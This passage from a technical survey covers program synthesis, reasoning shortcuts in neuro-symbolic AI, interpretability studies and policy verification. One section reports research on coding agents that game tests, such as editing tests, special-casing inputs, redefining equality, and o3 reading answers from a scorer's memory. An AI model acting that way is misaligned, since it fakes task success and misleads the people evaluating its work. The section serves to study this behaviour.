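That is 9 symbols, not counting brackets and commas. A lookup table handles a test with a line such as "if a = 2, return 6, otherwise…". Each line takes 5 symbols ("if", "=", "a", "2" and "6") if the first number is different in every test. The last test needs only its answer, so n tests take 5(n − 1) + 1 symbols.

| Tests | Lookup table | Shorter than the 9-symbol median rule? | Shorter than a 40-symbol rule? |
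|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 symbol | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 6 symbols | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 11 symbols | No | Yes |
| 7 | 31 symbols | No | Yes |
| 8 | 36 symbols | No | Yes |
| 9 | 41 symbols | No | No |

The instructor wrote seven tests for this assignment, so a preference for short programs would reject the table by a wide margin. For a task whose rule takes 40 symbols, the same preference would favor the table until the ninth test. The table grows with every test while the rule stays the same length, so the rule is always shorter given enough tests. But if b happens to be the median in every test, the preference would select the wrong program, "return b", because it is shorter than both the table and the correct rule.

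In program repair, a simplicity prior is less likely to select the intended fix, because the program already passes most of its tests and a special case has to handle only the ones it fails. Qi and colleagues note that most of their bugs had a single failing test. One line of 5 symbols in front of the old program handles that test, however many others there are. If the proper fix needs more than 5 new symbols, a preference for the smallest patch selects the special case. Adding tests changes this only if the faulty program fails them.

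### Agents that pass tests without solving the task

Coding agents can special-case tests too, and they have more options than a synthesizer because they can often read and edit the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents take such shortcuts. It alters tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written description of the task. A program that follows the description must fail the altered tests, so every pass violates the description. On one altered version of SWE-bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time.

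Some agents edited the tests, and some special-cased the test inputs. Others redefined equality between values so that a wrong answer would count as right. Hiding the tests from the agents brought the rate of these behaviors close to zero.

The 76 percent does not estimate how often such a model cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, covers tasks that could be solved honestly. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30 percent) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 percent) at a broader set of software tasks. METR thinks the rate was probably higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring program. In one of these tasks, o3 was supposed to write faster code, but it wrote a program that looked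 up the correct answer in the scorer's memory and returned it.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The studies also observe finished models, so they can't establish where the special-casing came from. A plausible source is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. If a coding task rewards passing a test, training strengthens special-casing whenever it passes, regardless of the program's length.

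A preference for short programs would not have prevented these failures either. In *ImpossibleBench*, no program both passes the tests and does what the description asks, so the intended rule is not among the candidates. Adding tests makes a lookup table longer, so a preference for short programs counts against it, but a program that fetches the answers from the scorer stays the same length. To prevent this, the people who run the tests have to keep the answers where the program can't read them, or require a proof that the program meets a specification covering more than the tests.

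## Hybrid systems: right answers from wrongly learned concepts

The programs described so far work on text, numbers or grids, where every symbol is already separate and readable. A photograph has no such symbols, so hybrid systems use a neural network to turn the raw input into concepts, such as "red light" or "the digit 4", and fixed logical rules to turn those concepts into an answer.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a simplified driving task as an example. The network looks at an image from a dashboard camera and might give a probability of 0.9 that it shows a red light and 0.2 that it shows a pedestrian. The rule is that the car must stop for either. Many hybrid systems then calculate

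P(answer) = Σ P(c),

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts c for which the rules give that answer. If the two concepts are independent, the only combination that lets the car go, no red light and no pedestrian, has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. "Stop" therefore has a probability of 0.92.

People write the rules and supply the correct answer for each training image. They usually don't label the concepts, because labeling everything in every image is expensive. Training adjusts the network until the rules give the right answers.

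Hybrid systems are meant to produce reasoning that people can read and check. A user can trace "stop" back to "red light", and engineers can reuse the same network with other rules. Both uses depend on the network labeling red lights correctly, and correct answers don't ensure that. If the rule is to stop for red lights and pedestrians, a network that swaps the two labels still stops the car at the right times.

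This is a reasoning shortcut, a right answer reached through concepts that do not mean what the rules assume. When the car stops for a pedestrian, it will give a red light as the reason. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the same network in an ambulance, with a rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency. In an emergency, the ambulance would then not stop for people in the road.

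### Two sums and sixty mappings

The standard illustration uses handwritten digits. The network reads one image at a time, the rule adds the two readings, and the training data give only the sums. Marconato and colleagues' smallest case has two training examples: images of 4 and 5 with the sum 9, and images of 3 and 2 with the sum 5.

Suppose first that the network must read each of the four kinds of image as a different number from 2, 3, 4 and 5. Four mappings fit both sums. The last two columns show what each mapping predicts for two further examples.

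| Mapping | Readings of 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 + 5 (should be 10) | 5 + 3 (should be 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 and 5 swapped | 2, 3, 5, 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 swapped | 3, 2, 4, 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Both pairs swapped | 3, 2, 5, 4 | 8 | 6 |

Adding the example 5 + 3 = 8 removes all three wrong mappings, while 5 + 5 = 10 removes only two.

A real network can use all ten digits and can read images of two different digits as the same digit. Ten ordered pairs of digits sum to 9 and six sum to 5, which gives 60 possible mappings. One of them maps 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 4, 1, 3 and 6, respectively. Adding either of the two further examples leaves six mappings, and adding both leaves only the intended one.

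Another way to remove shortcuts is to train the network on a second task with the same images. Giving the product of each pair as well as the sum still leaves all four mappings in the table, because neither depends on the order of the numbers. Marconato and colleagues incorrectly state that adding the product leaves only the intended mapping. If the data also showed whether the first digit was larger than the second, only the intended mapping would remain.

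### When complete data are not enough

The training data in the example above were incomplete. When the training set contains every pair of digits, addition has no shortcuts for a network that reads each image separately, because two images of the same digit add up to twice that digit, and no two digits have the same double. In 2023, Kaifu Wang and colleagues proved more generally that if repeating a concept gives a different answer for each concept, then the error on the concepts goes toward zero as the error on the answers does.

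Other rules fail this condition. "Exclusive or" (XOR) takes two digits, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. There are only four possible inputs, so the training data can easily include all of them without errors. Even then, a network that reads both digits together can take 15 shortcuts. The inputs 00 and 11 both have the answer 0, so the network can read each of them as either 00 or 11, which gives four possibilities. The inputs 01 and 10 give another four. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 mappings with perfect answers, only one of which is intended. If the network reads each digit separately, one shortcut remains, which reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

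Training doesn't correct this because P(answer) adds up the probabilities of all combinations that lead to the right answer, so moving probability from one of them to another leaves the total unchanged. If M combinations lead to the same answer, a network that reads the concepts jointly can map those combinations onto one another in M^M ways. In the driving task, three of the four combinations of red light and pedestrian mean "stop", which gives 3^3 = 27 mappings, 26 of which are shortcuts. More images would not reduce that number, even with correct rules and no errors in the data.

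### Shortcuts as symmetries

Many of these shortcuts are symmetries of the constraints, meaning ways to rename the concepts while keeping every training answer correct. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) develops this account for one-to-one mappings, in which no two concepts share a name.

Their first example has images of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and two training sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight one-to-one mappings from images to digits fit both sums, because either pair of images can be read as 0 and 3, and each pair can be read in either order (2 × 2 × 2). Labeling the image of 0 also determines the reading of 3, but no sum connects the two pairs, so 1 and 2 remain interchangeable until one of them is labeled too.

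Checking swaps finds some shortcuts but not all of them. If exchanging two readings in a mapping that fits gives another mapping that fits, the task has a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that every task without shortcuts passes this check, but they also give an example of a task that passes and still has shortcuts. It has images of 0, 1 and 2, and its constraints require the second reading to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, with 0 following 2. Every swap breaks a constraint. But raising all three readings by one gives 1, 2, 0, raising them again gives 2, 0, 1, and both of these mappings fit. A single label would remove both shortcuts. The example also shows that a task can have shortcuts even when its constraints connect all of its images.

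The restriction to one-to-one mappings leaves out shortcuts that merge concepts. In a task called MNIST-Half, the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and the network can read each digit as any number from 0 to 4. The intended mapping is the only one-to-one mapping that fits these sums. But a network that reads 0 and 1 correctly, 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 also gets every sum right, and ordinary training doesn't prevent it from reading 2 and 4 as the same number. Takemura and colleagues leave open which general conditions would guarantee a unique mapping.

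They also wrote a program that searches for shortcuts before anyone trains a network. They prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but their search took less than a second on each of eight benchmark tasks. On MNIST-EvenOdd, which trains on the sums of some pairs of digits that are both even or both odd, the search found 35 shortcuts, or one if the mapping had to be one-to-one. Fixing the readings of two digits removed them all.

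The driving tasks were much harder, and the search reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts on both. The researchers removed the shortcuts from one task by fixing the meaning of one network output at a time, but they had to fix all 21 outputs. This method failed on the other task. They tested both tasks with only a few artificial examples, so a full training set may leave fewer shortcuts.

### Labeled concepts and prototypes

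The most direct remedy is to label concepts in the training images and penalize the network for misidentifying them. If the network processes a whole scene at once, ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept. Processing each object separately reduces the number of labels needed, but the system then needs a way to locate the objects. Large pretrained vision models could supply labels with little human effort, though they sometimes get even basic concepts wrong. In Marconato and colleagues' overview of published results, concept labels prevented shortcuts in tasks with digits and geometric shapes, but not in the driving task with real images.

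*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reduces the labeling required to as little as one image per concept. Its network maps each image to a point in an abstract space, and a concept's prototype is the average of the points for its labeled images. The probability that a new image shows a concept is proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the image's point to that concept's prototype. Each training step therefore depends on both how closely the image resembles the labeled examples and whether the rules give the right answer.

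They compared this with DeepProbLog, a well-known hybrid system that adds up probabilities as in the formula above. With one labeled image per concept, prototypes raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed concepts and false detections, from 4 to 96 percent on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25 to 94 percent on a task about patterns of colored shapes.

The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, separate from images of other concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's count of the remaining shortcuts depends on this assumption. According to Marconato and colleagues, when it holds, one label per concept removes as many shortcuts as full labeling. It probably holds better for handwritten digits than for street scenes. Prototypes also improved concept learning on the driving task, but Marconato and colleagues list them among the methods that did not eliminate its shortcuts.

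Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, reran a version of the prototype method and tested their own method. Their method starts with a list of concept combinations that fit each answer. It gives more weight to combinations in which the images resemble the labeled examples, and trains the network toward those. It also needs one labeled image per concept, and when there are too many possible combinations to list, the ones included must represent them well. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs. In the Sudoku task, the network sees a four-by-four board of handwritten digits, and the training data show only whether the board is valid.

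| Method | EvenOdd: digits | EvenOdd: sums | Sudoku: digits | Sudoku: boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method without labeled images | 27% | 5% | 32% | 76% |
| Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes | 85% | 74% | 99% | 91% |
| Galván-López and colleagues' method | 96% | 93% | 99% | 90% |

In the first Sudoku result, a shortcut let the network judge 76 percent of boards correctly while reading only 32 percent of digits correctly. All 24 ways of renaming the four digits leave a board's validity unchanged, so the network couldn't learn the right names from any number of boards. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the wrong readings did lead to wrong sums, because the test combined even digits with odd ones and the training data never did.

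Prototypes averaged 85 percent on MNIST-EvenOdd, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Galván-López and colleagues attribute this to runs that still ended in shortcuts. Logically, fixing the meanings of two digits is enough for this task, yet some runs failed with labels for all ten. One labeled image fixes a digit's meaning only if the network groups other images of that digit with it.

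### Rules in a matrix

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) changes how the rules influence training. It writes the rules as rows of a matrix, then uses simple arithmetic on this matrix and the network's outputs to measure how strongly the outputs violate each rule. Training reduces these violations.

On MNIST-Half, this method read 41 percent of digits correctly with the four original sums. Adding 0 + 2 raised the figure to 68 percent, and also adding 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 raised it to 99.5 percent. About 41 percent of the test images are 0s and 1s, so the network probably learned those two digits and misread the rest.

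The improvement is only partly due to removing shortcuts. Once the data include 0 + 2 = 2, the digit 2 has only one possible reading, which determines the readings of 3 and 4. No shortcut remains, so the errors at 68 percent must come from another difficulty in training. Takemura and Inoue also report that DeepProbLog got 0.2 percent of digits right in every version of the task. That is far below random guessing even where no shortcut exists, so it is weak evidence about how well DeepProbLog avoids shortcuts.

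The method's rules also contain more information than addition does. One rule requires that if the sum is 5, the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3, whereas addition would also allow 1 and 4. Writing such a rule requires knowing which digits produced each sum, which is close to labeling the concepts.

A second experiment tested a different kind of shortcut. The training data had no labeled 6s, but a rule required that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never reading a turned image as a 9. A network trained with Semantic Loss, a common method that penalizes outputs for breaking the rules, never read a turned 6 as a 9 and recognized none of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue's method recognized 92 percent of the 6s and, in the reverse task with no labeled 9s, 66 percent of the 9s.

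### Showing which concepts are uncertain

If labels are too expensive, a system can at least show which concepts are unreliable. BEARS, a 2024 method described by Marconato and colleagues, trains several networks on the same task while encouraging differences in how they identify concepts. One network may classify pedestrians as red lights, and another may do the opposite. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for these two concepts and high confidence for green lights, on which the networks agree.

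BEARS works without concept labels, but it needs five to ten networks and doesn't remove the shortcuts. Agreement between the networks doesn't prove that a concept is right, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

A single network that treats concepts as independent usually can't express this kind of doubt. Suppose the XOR task shows a 1 and a 0. The answer fits both the correct reading, 10, and the flipped one, 01, so each should have a probability of one half. A network that gives each digit an independent probability of one half also assigns a quarter to 00 and a quarter to 11, which both give the wrong answer. Training therefore favors a network that is confident in one reading, even the wrong one. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this with a single network that fills in the concepts over several steps, so later concepts can depend on earlier ones. According to Marconato and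 colleagues, it matches or improves on BEARS in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy.

These measures of uncertainty can also reduce the amount of labeling needed, because people can label the most uncertain concepts first. Chan and Cotterell's system similarly asks about the input on which the surviving programs disagree most.

### Would a preference for simple mappings help?

In program synthesis, the rule is ambiguous but its symbols have fixed meanings. For example, "second word" and "last word" are different rules, but everyone agrees which word in a name is second. A hybrid system is given the rule, and the ambiguity is in what the symbols mean. In both cases, an example helps only if the candidates give different answers to it. For XOR and the Sudoku boards, no example of the task can distinguish the intended mapping from the alternatives, so the missing information has to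 come from outside the task's answers, as it did with Nora's preferences.

A system that learns its rules as well as its concepts can get both wrong. Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which the system must learn whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs include every combination of odd and even except an even digit followed by an odd one. If 1 stands for odd and 0 for even, the rule "subtract the second from the first" fits all the training pairs but gives −1 for the missing combination. Labeling the digits would not rule out this subtraction rule.

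A simplicity preference over mappings would remove some shortcuts. In the XOR task, a mapping that reads the two digits together needs a two-bit entry for each of the four inputs, or 8 bits. A mapping that reads each digit separately needs one bit for 0 and one for 1, or 2 bits. Preferring the shorter kind eliminates 14 of the 15 shortcuts. The last one, which exchanges 0 and 1, is as short as the intended mapping. Renaming concepts doesn't make a mapping longer, so a preference for short mappings doesn't distinguish among the 24 ways to name the Sudoku digits either. It might even favor merging concepts, because if the car only has to decide when to stop, a single concept for "pedestrian or red light" is enough.

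In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026), networks start with simple but misleading features. They switch to more complex ones when this saves more bits in describing the data than it adds to the model. The paper concerns ordinary networks, but its reasoning suggests that more data would not make a hybrid system switch from a reasoning shortcut to the intended concepts. The shortcut already gets every training answer right, so switching would save no bits in describing the data.

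There seem to be no direct tests of a simplicity preference in hybrid systems. The closest evidence comes from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which considers all 256 ways to assign four codes to four objects that differ in two yes-or-no properties. Eight of these mappings encode each property separately, 16 are one-to-one but scramble the properties, four give every object the same code, and the rest fall in between. The paper reports that networks naturally favor simpler mappings. Its ideal mapping is simple but still gives each object a different code, as the first eight do.

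The XOR task has the same 256 mappings. Four of the eight ideal mappings give the right answer to every XOR question: the intended mapping, one that exchanges the two digits, one that flips both digits, and one that exchanges and flips them. A network that always learned an ideal mapping could therefore still learn any of three shortcuts, each as simple as the intended mapping.

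## Studies of readers: do people understand learned programs?

A hybrid system may output "red light" as the reason it stopped, but nobody can read how its neural network recognizes a red light. A system that learns only a program has no such network, and developers often call its programs interpretable for that reason. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) write in *Inductive logic programming at 30* that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. But Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) point out in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that a neural network is also a program, written in a language for adding layers and nodes, so being a program can't be enough to make something interpretable.

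In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a stricter standard. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its rule to people, who must then perform better than they would after studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that experiments should measure comprehensibility by testing whether people can use a rule correctly.

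Such experiments measure several abilities, including predicting outputs. Nguyen and colleagues had 50 students read functions of fewer than 15 lines and predict exactly what they would return. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reuses these tasks to test language models. In other studies, people apply a rule to new cases, state it in their own words, or spot that it is wrong. A person can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For example, someone who reads the rule "last word" can correctly predict that it returns "Gogh" for "Vincent van Gogh" without noticing that the user wanted "van Gogh".

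### Family trees and invented chemistry

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after briefly studying the program and putting it away. The paper's first experiment was more lenient than this definition because participants saw the program again beside the first question.

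The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language. Each student read four programs that defined family relations under the uninformative name "p". Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules, while others saw "q1" and "q2". Two of the four programs had a helper that defined "parent" under the name "p1" for the other rules to use. The students answered seven questions about each program and suggested a meaningful name for p.

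| Relation | Rules without helper | Rules with helper | Students who named it correctly | Their score (of 7) | Score with a wrong name | Average, all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Shorter programs were not reliably easier to understand. Students did best on great-grandparents, which took eight rules without the helper, and worst on ancestors, which took four. The ancestor program is recursive: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y. All the students read the programs in the order of the table, so practice may have helped with great-grandparents and fatigue may have hurt with ancestors. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a simplicity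 prior will also produce readable programs. Recursion lets a short program handle family trees, lists or texts of any size, but these readers found it the hardest to follow.

Shortening a program while keeping its meaning may help readers understand it in difficult conditions. Students scored about 1.6 points higher with the helper that shortened the great-grandparent program when the program used meaningless names and they answered the questions before trying to name it, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.09). Familiar names such as "father" also made programs easier to understand. Training probably matters too, because 13 of 16 computer science students in a pilot study answered every question correctly.

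The second experiment tested Michie's ultra-strong standard on 43 other students. It disguised the grandparent rule as a rule about chemical reactions. Of the 22 students asked to work out the rule from examples, 13 tried to state it and one got it right. The 21 who did not state it correctly averaged 1.8 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they read the rules that Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, had learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.2. A separate group that saw the rules straight away averaged 4.3, which was not significantly different.

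This was the first demonstration that a machine could meet Michie's standard. The starting score makes the gain look somewhat larger than it was, because five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers and guessing on those alone would average 2.5. The study also compared the learned rules only with no explanation, so it doesn't show whether a diagram or an English sentence would have worked better.

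### Explanations that made players worse

Learned rules can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses called the Island Game. Players take turns claiming one of nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

A logic learner called MIPlain found rules for winning in one, two and three moves. The two-move rule is to make two pairs while leaving the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is free. The opponent can block only one of the two pairs. The three-move rule is to make exactly one pair, so that after the opponent blocks it, the player can use the two-move rule.

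The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, chosen from 90 because their initial scores were close to average. All practised on nine positions and learned which moves were right. Half also saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules. Everyone then played 15 new positions. The explanations improved play when a win was two moves away (p = 0.028), made no difference at one move, and made play worse at three (p = 0.005). A strict correction for testing three kinds of position would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harmful effect would remain significant.

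Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already play it well.

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns how large a set of possible programs a person can search while learning. They estimate the number of programs with n rules as

m^n × p^((1+j)n),

where m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of basic predicates, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. Here m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number by 32. From what players wrote about their strategies, Ai and colleagues put the limit at two rules for the online group, or 1,024 programs, and at four rules for a small group of students, or about a million. The three-move strategy takes seven rules, which corresponds to about 34 billion.

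The other limit is on the effort of applying the rule, estimated by adding up the symbols a person must handle at each step. Applying the rule has to take less effort than solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game. The rule for a one-move win doesn't meet this limit, since following it amounts to looking for the winning move.

The window fits all three results, but Ai and colleagues set the first limit using the same experiment it is supposed to explain. The window needs a test on new games before anyone can rely on the numbers.

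The written answers also show that stating a strategy is much harder than using it. For two-move wins, only 3 of 70 descriptions from the online players were good by the researchers' criteria. Players who described the strategy badly had still chosen the right move 41 to 49 percent of the time. Nobody gave a good description of the three-move strategy.

People may understand learned programs better when they are taught in smaller steps. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that the order in which people learn two tasks can affect how well they understand them, and that explanations of an earlier task can improve understanding of a later one. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tried to teach people an active learning strategy using explanations written by a language model, and found that this is not yet a solution.

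### Would a reader notice the wrong rule?

No reader in these experiments had to judge whether a program was the one somebody wanted. The grandfather program shows how easily a wrong program can go unnoticed. In the version with the helper, as Muggleton and colleagues print it, X is the grandfather of Y if X is a parent of Y's father. This definition includes a father's mother and leaves out a mother's father. If the students saw this version, it may be one reason only 28 of 78 named the relation correctly.

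In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this kind of judgment directly. They showed 62 people a grid on which a blue team plays capture the flag, along with a specification that limited the team's plans. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, which states what must be true and when, for example that a player must always avoid opponents and must reach the flag within a certain time. Participants decided whether every plan that met the specification would win, answering that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. They earned extra money for each correct answer.

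Average accuracy was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who called every one valid would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants saw the specifications as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only problem. Length and nesting also made no significant difference, though the specifications were all fairly short (17 to 49 symbols). People who knew formal methods did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.28), but the 13 participants most familiar with them were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

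Participants tended to judge valid specifications correctly (right answers outnumbered wrong ones by 0.82 standard deviations) but to misjudge specifications that allowed blue to lose (wrong answers outnumbered right ones by 1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, instead of looking for a plan that lost. They found signs of a similar bias when they reanalyzed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants had all studied or worked with a related logic.

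This bias matters for learned programs because an unintended rule fits all the user's examples. A reader who checks the rule by thinking of a typical case will usually find that it works. Mayer and colleagues found in their study of data extraction that many users don't read the program at all.

In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had some participants learn actively, with or without feedback. Accuracy averaged 65 percent, and neither kind of active learning significantly changed it. Siu and colleagues recommend asking people which of several specifications is valid and showing them examples of what each one allows. Both changes would make a losing plan easier to find.

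Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called formal specifications interpretable. None of the papers had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

### Reviewing code from language models

Studies of programmers suggest that professional tools don't remove the difficulty of understanding generated code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers generally said they understood generated code less well than code they had written themselves, and their scores on a comprehension test were consistent with this. The gap may have little to do with the code itself, because people who write a program remember why they wrote it that way. One participant said human-written code was easier to understand, but the example they gave had been generated. Seven participants had started requesting smaller pieces of code at a time.

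Asking a model for a specification as well as a program gives people something shorter to check, but they have to understand the specification too. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested programmers on postconditions, logical statements of what must be true after a function has run. The programmers judged them poorly and were overconfident, which closely resembles what Siu and colleagues found with temporal logic.

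### Scores that leave out the reader

Experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers score programs automatically. They mostly study programmatic policies, which are programs that choose an agent's actions in a game or control task.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) translate each policy into plain Python that performs one operation after another. They use the time the program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. Decision trees were more interpretable than neural networks when measured by running time, because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a network could score better than a tree on size. No type of policy gave the best balance of performance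 and interpretability on every task.

Neither measure accounts for meaning. The translated programs call their inputs s[0], s[1] and so on, whatever they represent. Replacing "father" with "q1" would improve a program's score for size, although Muggleton and colleagues found that familiar names help readers.

Bashir and colleagues use language models in place of human readers. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in ordinary language, a second tries to rebuild the program from the explanation, and a third checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon. The score measures how closely the rebuilt program's behavior matches the original's, taking the best of five attempts.

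On ten classic tasks, such as sorting, the models rebuilt every clear program and none of the deliberately unreadable versions. The researchers then added lines that had no effect to 20 synthesized policies for a strategy game. The rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals 94.5 percent of the time with no added lines, 86.6 percent with 10 and 73.2 percent with 23. A policy picked at random from the rest of the set agreed with the original 73.3 percent of the time, so by this measure the explanations of the programs with 23 extra lines did not help.

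The score responds to clutter, but nobody has shown that it tracks what people find hard. Bashir and colleagues caution that a model may have more information about a game than the intended reader does, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. A misunderstanding can also go undetected if the rebuilt program behaves like the original. In their example, the explanation lost the fact that training workers had top priority, but the rebuilt program behaved the same because early in the game the player could not yet do anything else that used resources.

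### Exact programs and unnamed features

The best argument for readable programs is that the reader sees the program that runs. An explanation of a neural network is separate from the network and may misdescribe it. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained decision trees to imitate networks that play games. In one test with a simulated moon lander, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78 percent of situations, so someone who read the tree perfectly would still mispredict the network in the other 22 percent. If the tree itself flew the lander, tracing it would correctly predict every action, but the tree earned less than half of the network's reward in this test.

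This advantage shrinks as programs grow. Kohler and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton's argument that a very deep decision tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its learned scheduling programs to a depth of four, partly because people struggle with large ones. Programs this small may not be able to solve hard tasks. None of Kohler and colleagues' simplified policies could solve the video game Seaquest, in which 180 numbers describe each situation.

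A small program can also be hard to understand if its symbols mean nothing to the reader. For the game Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues' network reduces the screen to 16 numbers, which the tree uses to choose an action. One path chooses action 7 if F13 is above 0.81, F7 is at most 1.97 and F11 is at most 20.08. In their study, 50 people had to work out which action the tree would choose. They could do this by comparing numbers, without knowing whether the agent was chasing food or running from a ghost, so even a perfect score would not show that they could spot a bad strategy.

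The moon lander's inputs are quantities such as speed, angle and whether a leg touches the ground, so a reader can judge whether a rule about them makes sense. Naming F13 would help only if the name were accurate. In a hybrid system that has learned a reasoning shortcut, the names are readable but wrong, and a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the text of the rules.

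## Verification: what can be proved about a learned program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification on every allowed input. The proof can cover cases that readers miss, since they tend to check a rule by thinking of a typical case. A specification usually pairs a postcondition with a precondition, which states what inputs the program must handle.

Suppose the specification for the surname rules has one precondition, that the name contains at least two words, and one postcondition, that the output is one of those words. "Second word" splits the name at its spaces into words w₁ to wₙ and returns w₂, which exists because the precondition requires n to be at least 2. "Last word" returns wₙ. Both outputs are words of the name, so both rules meet the specification for every allowed name. The rule that returns everything from the fifth character on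 does not meet it, because for "Grace Hopper" it returns "e Hopper", which is not a word of the name.

A specification for a program that extracts surnames might require the output to be a single word. A librarian who files Vincent van Gogh under "Gogh" wants the last word of the name, but a program that returns the second word, "van", would also pass. For someone who wants "van Gogh", the specification itself is wrong, and a verifier would reject the program they need because its output has two words.

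A stricter postcondition could require that no word of the name come after the output. Only "last word" would then pass, but the postcondition would just repeat the rule. Verification is more useful when the program is long and the requirement is short, as in a game where the program must never lose.

### Turning a network into a tree

In reinforcement learning, the best policies are often neural networks, which are hard to verify. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use a network only as a teacher. Their method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate the network, and the tree then does the job itself:

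1. The network plays the game, and VIPER records its action in each state.
2. VIPER trains a tree to choose the same actions.
3. The tree plays, and VIPER looks up what the network would have done in the states that the tree reached.
4. VIPER adds these states to the data, trains a new tree and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the best tree.

The third step is necessary because a tree's mistakes lead it into states that the network never visits. VIPER also concentrates on the states where a mistake would cost most. The weight of a state s is

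V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onward, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a. The difference is the cost of the worst possible action. In the video game Pong, it is small while the ball is far away and large just before the ball reaches the paddle. With these weights, a tree of 769 nodes played Atari's Pong perfectly. An older method without them needed 7,967 nodes.

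A tree's thresholds divide the possible states into regions with one action each. If the physics of the game is also linear within regions, the tree and the game together can be written as a large set of linear inequalities. The solver Z3 searches for a state that satisfies these inequalities and violates the specification. If no such state exists, the tree meets the specification.

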